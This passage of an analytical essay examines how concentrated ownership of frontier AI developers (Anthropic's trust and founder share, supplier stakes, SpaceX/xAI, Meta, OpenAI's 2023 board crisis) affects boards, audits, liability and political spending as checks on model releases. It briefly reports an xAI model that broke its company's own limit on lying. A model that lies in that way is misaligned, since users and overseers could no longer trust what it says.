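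Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees, although Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. Its newer members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment was reported in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical expertise can still choose competent directors, but they would depend on others to judge whether a biological test was any good.

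For three years, outsiders could not read the trust agreement. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a failsafe against the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. An online critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the unpublished details could leave the Trust with no real power, even if nobody intended it. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque. Anthropic published the agreement with its listing documents four days later.

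The critique was partly right about who could override the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own special shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Having to persuade their staff is a real obstacle for the founders. But employees who own stock gain when the company grows, so they may not always side with the trustees.

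Outside shareholders will find it hard to defend the Trust in court. Sharma explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's current value, this would probably take tens of billions of dollars of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting company can also enforce the agreement, but some of them might be the ones breaking it.

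The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or blocking a release. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has never needed to, has settled disagreements privately, or has been reluctant to use its powers.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total. Buyers got ordinary shares with one vote each, but the founders had arranged to keep a majority of the votes.

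Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. The share belongs to a company organised by the seven founders and has no claim on profits. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

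*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic's structure protects the founders' control better than ten-vote shares would, because they would still have 50.1% of the votes if the company doubled its number of ordinary shares. Their economic stakes are much smaller. Thairath Online cites a Forbes estimate of at least 1.6% for each founder, which gives the total of about 11% in the table.

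No single founder controls the special share. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. A split among the founders could therefore give public investors real influence over the vote.

The listing weakened investors more than it weakened the Trust. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two. The founders' share now decides all three of those seats. The Trust kept its four seats, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board in one election.

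Anthropic has also used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle board nominations. Anthropic put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

### Chip and cloud companies as owners

Frontier developers need more chips and computing power than they can build for themselves, and a few of their suppliers now own large stakes in them. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including shares it bought alongside the listing. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them into shares.

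Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock in a private sale at the time of the listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the rest.

Several of these companies also have stakes in Anthropic's rivals:

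- Microsoft said it held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring.
- OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it and Nvidia $30 billion.
- Nvidia invested in xAI before SpaceX acquired it.
- Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI developer.

These stakes bring very little formal control. The suppliers' shares in Anthropic have no votes except where the law requires them, and the Trust and the founders elect the whole board between them. Amazon could not use its Anthropic shares to force or veto a release. If it sold them to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting shares, but the founders would still have their 50.1%. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director.

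Suppliers have more influence through contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. It warned investors that cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of other developers they had invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. It described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

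Other suppliers are also lenders or competitors. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The financing could reach $42 billion at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it also rents chips from SpaceX, so it depends on a company whose AI models compete with Claude.

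Sharma suggests boards work out what a 90-day delay to a release would cost. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon for computing power, if spread evenly over their terms, would come to about $2.3 billion a month, or $7 billion for the 90 days. Much of that computing power would still serve existing customers during the delay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, so the company could afford to hold back a dangerous model for a few months.

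A longer pause would be harder for Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so if a pause made Anthropic miss a target, it might also lose some of the money it needed to continue the pause.

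## How concentrated ownership affects each kind of check

A controlling owner can overrule a company's own staff far more easily than they can overrule a government, and most of the other checks fall between the two.

### Why outsiders cannot own most American law firms

An employer can weaken a professional's independence without affecting their licence. Suppose a state licensed the biologists who sign off a developer's tests for biological weapons risk. The licensing board could punish a biologist for a dishonest signature, but it could not stop an owner from promoting the most agreeable biologists and cutting the budgets of the rest.

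American law protects lawyers and doctors from this partly by limiting who can own their firms. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which almost every state has adopted in some form, bars nonlawyers from owning part of a law firm or directing its lawyers' judgement. An outside investor might want a lawyer to settle a case quickly because the next one pays better, even if the client would do better at trial. A lawyer who owned the firm might be tempted too, but could be disbarred for it, a penalty that investors don't face. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021, partly in the hope that outside money would make legal help easier to get.

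Many states have a similar rule for medical practices, known as the ban on the corporate practice of medicine. Investors often get around it by having a doctor own the practice on paper while a management company they own employs the office staff, sets the budget and takes much of the profit as a fee. The rule also has exceptions, and investors can own hospitals in most of the country.

A state could require licensed professionals to own a majority of any firm that audits frontier developers. Most states already require licensed accountants to own a majority of an accounting firm, and a similar rule here would stop a developer's investors from buying control of its auditor. A state could hardly require licensed engineers to own the developer itself, because a frontier developer needs far more money than they could raise.

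### Deaths after private equity firms bought hospitals

Hospitals offer some evidence on what happens when a new owner takes charge of professionals. Private equity firms buy businesses with money from investors and lenders, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a September 2025 study by Sneha Kannan and colleagues that compared 49 hospitals bought by these firms with 293 similar hospitals. The data, on older and disabled Americans insured by Medicare between 2009 and 2019, included more than seven million emergency visits.

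The researchers measured how much the death rate changed at each group of hospitals, then took the difference:

Effect = (rate after − rate before, at purchased hospitals) − (rate after − rate before, at comparison hospitals)

This method removes lasting differences between the hospitals, as well as national trends that affected both groups equally. It cannot remove the effect of anything else that changed only at the purchased hospitals.

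Emergency deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 visits at the purchased hospitals relative to the others, a 13% increase on the earlier rate. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports a p-value of 0.009, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

The purchased hospitals also cut emergency department salary spending by 18% relative to the others, and their full-time staff by 11.6%. The researchers think these cuts probably caused the deaths. Intensive care fits this explanation less well, because salaries fell by 16% there too, but Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in mortality. The purchased hospitals sent more patients elsewhere, especially sicker ones, which may have hidden some of the harm.

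Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit:

- *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* covered more than 21 million Medicare patients. After a purchase, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the study found no significant differences for the other four conditions it examined.
- *Heart Failure Care and Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* compared 41 purchased hospitals with 192 others and found no clear change in deaths. Its estimate was a rise of 0.7 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 1.8.
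- Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

Together, the studies suggest that a new owner can make care more dangerous even when every doctor keeps their licence, but that this does not always happen. They are weaker evidence about founders, because a private equity firm often loads a hospital with debt and plans to sell it, whereas Zuckerberg has run Meta for more than 20 years. The studies also compare one type of owner with a mixture of others, so they cannot separate the effect of concentrated control from that of wanting a quick profit.

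The budget may be the easiest place for an AI developer's owner to interfere. An owner could weaken testing without ordering anyone to falsify a test, for example by halving the number of biologists. The remaining biologists could do honest work and still miss a danger that a larger team would have found.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had formal control but could not make much use of it. A non-profit board of six people controlled the company in 2023, and its investors could not vote on directors. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples in public.

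Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before everyone else. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

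Many employees had also been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

OpenAI's investors and staff prevailed over the directors without outvoting them. They won because most of the company's value lay in people who could leave, and Microsoft had the computers and money to employ them. The directors could have refused to give in, but they might have ended up controlling a company with almost no employees.

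The crisis is limited evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty, anger at an unexplained decision or fear for their shares, and it does not show which mattered most. A board that could show that a model had failed a biological weapons test might have kept more of its staff.

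Directors at a company controlled by its founder might not get even as far as OpenAI's did. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, only holders of a special class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive, and Musk controls that class, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" and noted that boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive.

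### Board rules that a controlled company can skip

American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have independent directors, but they relax the rules for controlled companies, in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. The table is based on Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) and, for the pay and nominations committees, on Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026).

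| Requirement | Most listed companies | Controlled companies |
|---|---|---|
| Most directors are independent | Yes | No |
| Independent directors oversee nominations to the board | Yes | No |
| Independent directors oversee executives' pay | Yes | No |
| Directors hold regular meetings without managers | Yes | Yes |
| An audit committee has at least three members, all independent | Yes | Yes |
| The audit committee hires and dismisses the financial auditor | Yes | Yes |
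| The company has an internal audit department | New York Stock Exchange only | New York Stock Exchange only |

The audit committee is therefore the main protection that a controlling owner cannot opt out of. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it, so Zuckerberg could not sit on Meta's committee. But his votes decide who sits on the board, and the committee's members come from the board. The exchanges also define independence mainly as independence from management. As Weil notes, neither exchange disqualifies a director just for owning a lot of stock.

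The committee's work is mostly financial. It has to ask whether the accounts are accurate, but no exchange rule requires it to assess the quality of a biological weapons test. Nasdaq, where Meta and Alphabet trade and SpaceX applied to list, does not require companies to have internal auditors, though most companies of their size have them.

Few companies use all the freedom they have. A 2024 study cited by Reuters found that insiders made up a majority of the board at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. In its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), Meta commits to a majority of independent directors even though the exchange does not require one, but the board can amend or waive the guidelines if it discloses the change. Meta elects every director annually as long as the ten-vote shares carry most of the votes, so Zuckerberg could replace the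 whole board at a single meeting.

SpaceX chose to use the exemptions. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also discloses that xAI subsidiaries have agreed to pay a total of about $20 billion under three leases for computing equipment owned by Valor, an investment firm. Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. An ordinary listed company would probably have to treat a director with that much business at stake as not independent, and it would still need a majority of independent directors on its board. The exemptions free a controlled company from the majority requirement.

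Suppose the directors had to decide whether to delay a new xAI model. A director whose firm leases chips to xAI might worry about xAI's ability to keep paying, even if Musk never mentioned the vote.

The White House accord asks each company to have an "independent committee" of its board receive safety reports. At a controlled company, the owner could fill that committee with people who meet every stock exchange rule on independence but share the owner's view of the risks.

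### Why owners pay for audits

Economists usually explain audits as a way for owners to protect themselves from managers. The classic version comes from *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. A manager who owns an entire company and spends $1 million of its money on a private jet bears the full cost. If the manager then sells 90% of the shares and buys another jet at the same price, the manager bears only $100,000 of the cost but still gets all the enjoyment.

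Investors expect this behaviour, so they offer less for the shares. The manager can get a better price by agreeing to supervision, such as an annual audit. An audit is worth buying when it raises the value of the shares by more than it costs.

By this argument, thousands of small shareholders need an audit because none of them can monitor the managers. A controlling owner can question the managers directly and so may need an audit less. An owner who is also the chief executive, like Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, would be paying an auditor to monitor his own conduct.

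Small shareholders in a controlled company still have reason to worry that the owner could take more than a fair share of the profits. An owner who wants to sell them more stock might therefore hire a respected auditor to reassure them. Fan and Wong (2005), in *Do External Auditors Perform a Corporate Governance Role in Emerging Markets?*, looked for this behaviour in eight East Asian economies, including Hong Kong, South Korea and Thailand.

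They used 3,672 annual observations of listed companies from 1994 to 1996. For each company they recorded the largest owner's share of the votes (V) and share of the profits (C), which often differed because many owners held shares through a chain of companies. For example, an owner with half of company A, which holds 30% of company B, controls 30% of B's votes but gets only 15% of its profits. Fan and Wong then estimated how votes and profits affected the chance that a company hired one of the five largest international accounting firms:

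Log-odds of hiring a top-five firm = a + b × V + c × C + other factors

The other factors included the company's size, debt, profitability, industry and country.

Among companies whose largest owner had at least 30% of the votes, the odds of hiring a top-five firm rose by almost half for each ten-percentage-point increase in the owner's share of the votes, all else equal (b = 0.039). The probability changed less because most of these companies hired a top-five firm anyway. For a typical company it was 84%, and a large increase in the owner's votes (one standard deviation) raised it to 88%. A larger share of the profits lowered the odds, though the evidence for this was weaker.

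The pattern appeared only among companies that often sold new shares. That fits the idea that owners accept a stricter auditor when they want investors' money and otherwise prefer to keep their affairs private.

The study shows only a modest correlation. Before statistical adjustments, 77.5% of companies with a powerful owner hired a top-five audit firm, compared with 74.6% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan and Wong also had to treat a famous name as a sign of quality, which is an imperfect measure because the five firms included Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. They cite research on China, where many listed companies switched to weaker auditors after the government made auditors more independent, and a study of Germany in which companies with more concentrated ownership had less demand for high-quality auditors.

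Anthropic raised about $94 billion from its listing, so it has the kind of reason to reassure investors that Fan and Wong describe. Meta and Google may have less reason, because they can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits. Either way, a company hires this kind of auditor to show investors that nobody is cheating them. Investors would care about a skipped biological weapons test only as far as it could lose the company money, for example through a lawsuit or a ban.

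Safety auditors also lack a protection that financial auditors have. Stock exchange rules have independent directors choose the financial auditor, while the Illinois act lets the developer decide who within the company hires the safety auditor. A legislature could assign the hiring of safety auditors to the audit committee. The controlling owner would still elect the committee's members, but could no longer dismiss an unwelcome auditor directly.

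### What a delay is worth to an owner

Suppose delaying a model for more biological testing would cost a developer $2 billion and avoid $1 billion of expected harm to the public. Without the delay, the developer would expect to pay for 10% of that harm, or $100 million, through fines and lawsuits.

An owner with a share s of the company would lose 2s billion dollars from the delay and save 0.1s billion.

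| Owner's share | Owner's loss from the delay | Owner's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 13% | $260 million | $13 million |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | $60 million |

The loss is 20 times the saving in every row, because s appears on both sides and cancels. A founder with 60% of the company and a pensioner with a few shares have the same financial reason to release the model.

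With these numbers the public might not want the delay either, since it costs more than the harm it prevents. But suppose the expected harm were $10 billion. The delay would prevent five times as much harm as it cost, yet the company would still save only $1 billion by spending $2 billion. It would profit from waiting only if it had to pay for more than 20% of the harm. Moving shares from one selfish owner to another would not change the decision, but a law that made developers liable for more of the damage could.

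Ownership changes who can override a check. A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a bad test result, unless that chief executive controls the shareholder votes. A fine, however, costs the company the same amount regardless of who owns it.

The calculation leaves out several things that could make owners behave differently.

Some owners hold shares in almost every company. If a pension fund owned 5% of the developer and 5% of every other company, and those other companies bore the rest of the $10 billion harm, the delay would cost the fund $100 million and save it $500 million, so the fund would want to wait. In practice, it would have less reason to wait, because an epidemic would do much of its harm to people rather than companies, and because the fund would also own chipmakers that profit from fast AI development. Even if such funds wanted to wait, Meta's founder could outvote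 all of them combined.

Controlling owners can also get private benefits that other shareholders do not share, such as the fame of building the first model of its kind or business for their other companies. SpaceX's filing shows that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, when Musk was Tesla's chief executive and owned about 20% of it. The filing contains no evidence that these purchases affected any safety decision, but an owner with such ties could gain from a release even if xAI's other shareholders did not.

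Personal blame could push a founder the other way. After a disaster, the founder would be much better known to the public than the company's small shareholders. In the original example, a founder with 13% of the company would lose a net $247 million from the delay. A founder worth many billions might willingly pay that to avoid responsibility for an epidemic. But the founder might also fear blame for losing the race to a rival, and that blame would probably come sooner.

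### AI money in the 2026 elections

An owner who cannot override a law can still try to influence the people who write it. In August 2025 OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by this side of the industry wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

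A rival network, Public First, favours tighter regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. They spent heavily both for and against him, and he lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI".

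The loss of that one primary, with large sums spent on both sides, is weak evidence that the money decided it. The loss might still discourage legislators in other states from regulating AI, but the RAISE Act was already law, and Illinois' governor signed the country's first audit requirement within weeks of the vote.

By autumn the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, at a time of widespread anger about data centres and jobs. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One advertisement attacked a North Carolina candidate for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it has an interest in presenting this as a winning message.

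Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The losses are only limited evidence for that claim, since Democrats won control of Congress and many Republicans without AI money lost too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that the groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

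Political influence outside elections is harder to see. New York weakened its bill before the governor signed it, and the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws, as large developers wanted. The public cannot tell how much private lobbying contributed to either decision.

None of this required a controlling owner. OpenAI's president does not control OpenAI, and companies with scattered shareholders also lobby, usually without asking them. Concentrated ownership mainly makes political spending easier to sustain, because a founder can use a large personal fortune and does not have to worry about investors objecting.

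A controlling owner can also reincorporate a company in a state with more favorable corporate law. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware court struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Such a move can make it harder for shareholders to sue, but it does not exempt a developer from California's or Illinois' AI laws, which do not depend on where a company is incorporated.

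### The case for a founder or trust in control

So far the calculation has assumed that owners care only about money. A founder who cares about preventing an epidemic could accept the $2 billion loss, and nobody could overrule the decision. The chief executive of a company with scattered shareholders would find this harder. The share price would fall, and an activist investor might buy a stake and campaign for new directors, who could replace the chief executive. The next chief executive would then be less willing to accept a similar loss.

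A trust that elects most of the board, like Anthropic's, could protect a cautious decision in the same way without a fortune at stake. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, the month of its listing, and its new shareholders had no power to stop it. But in February, under the same founders and trust, the company had dropped its promise to pause.

Supporters of founder control often make a similar argument about profits. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes investors who admire Musk's abilities so much that they see a lack of constraints on him as an advantage. The article argues that even his strongest admirers should be troubled by this arrangement. An investor could believe that Musk will make SpaceX enormously valuable and still doubt that he will share the gains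 fairly. Similarly, someone could be brilliant at building AI models and poor at judging when one is too dangerous to release.

NorthStar (2026), a Meta shareholder that campaigns for changes at the company, argues that Zuckerberg's control has repeatedly limited independent oversight, citing Meta's legal troubles and spending on virtual reality. A defender could answer that the same control lets a founder pursue projects that take longer than most investors are willing to wait, possibly including safety research.

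The AI developers' records do not settle the argument. xAI, under Musk's control, released a model that broke the company's own limit on lying. OpenAI, under a non-profit's control, missed the warnings before the Hugging Face incident, then paused some of its training twice. Google's founders and Meta's founder kept their majorities while their companies weakened or dropped pause pledges. Microsoft also trains large models and has no controlling owner, but one company is not enough to show what scattered shareholders would have done.

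A founder may also lose their good intentions while keeping their extra votes. CII (2026), an association of large institutional investors, objected that SpaceX's special shares have no expiry date, while a growing number of companies with unequal votes have adopted one. Under SpaceX's terms, the extra votes last until the holder transfers the shares, even if the holder no longer cares about safety.
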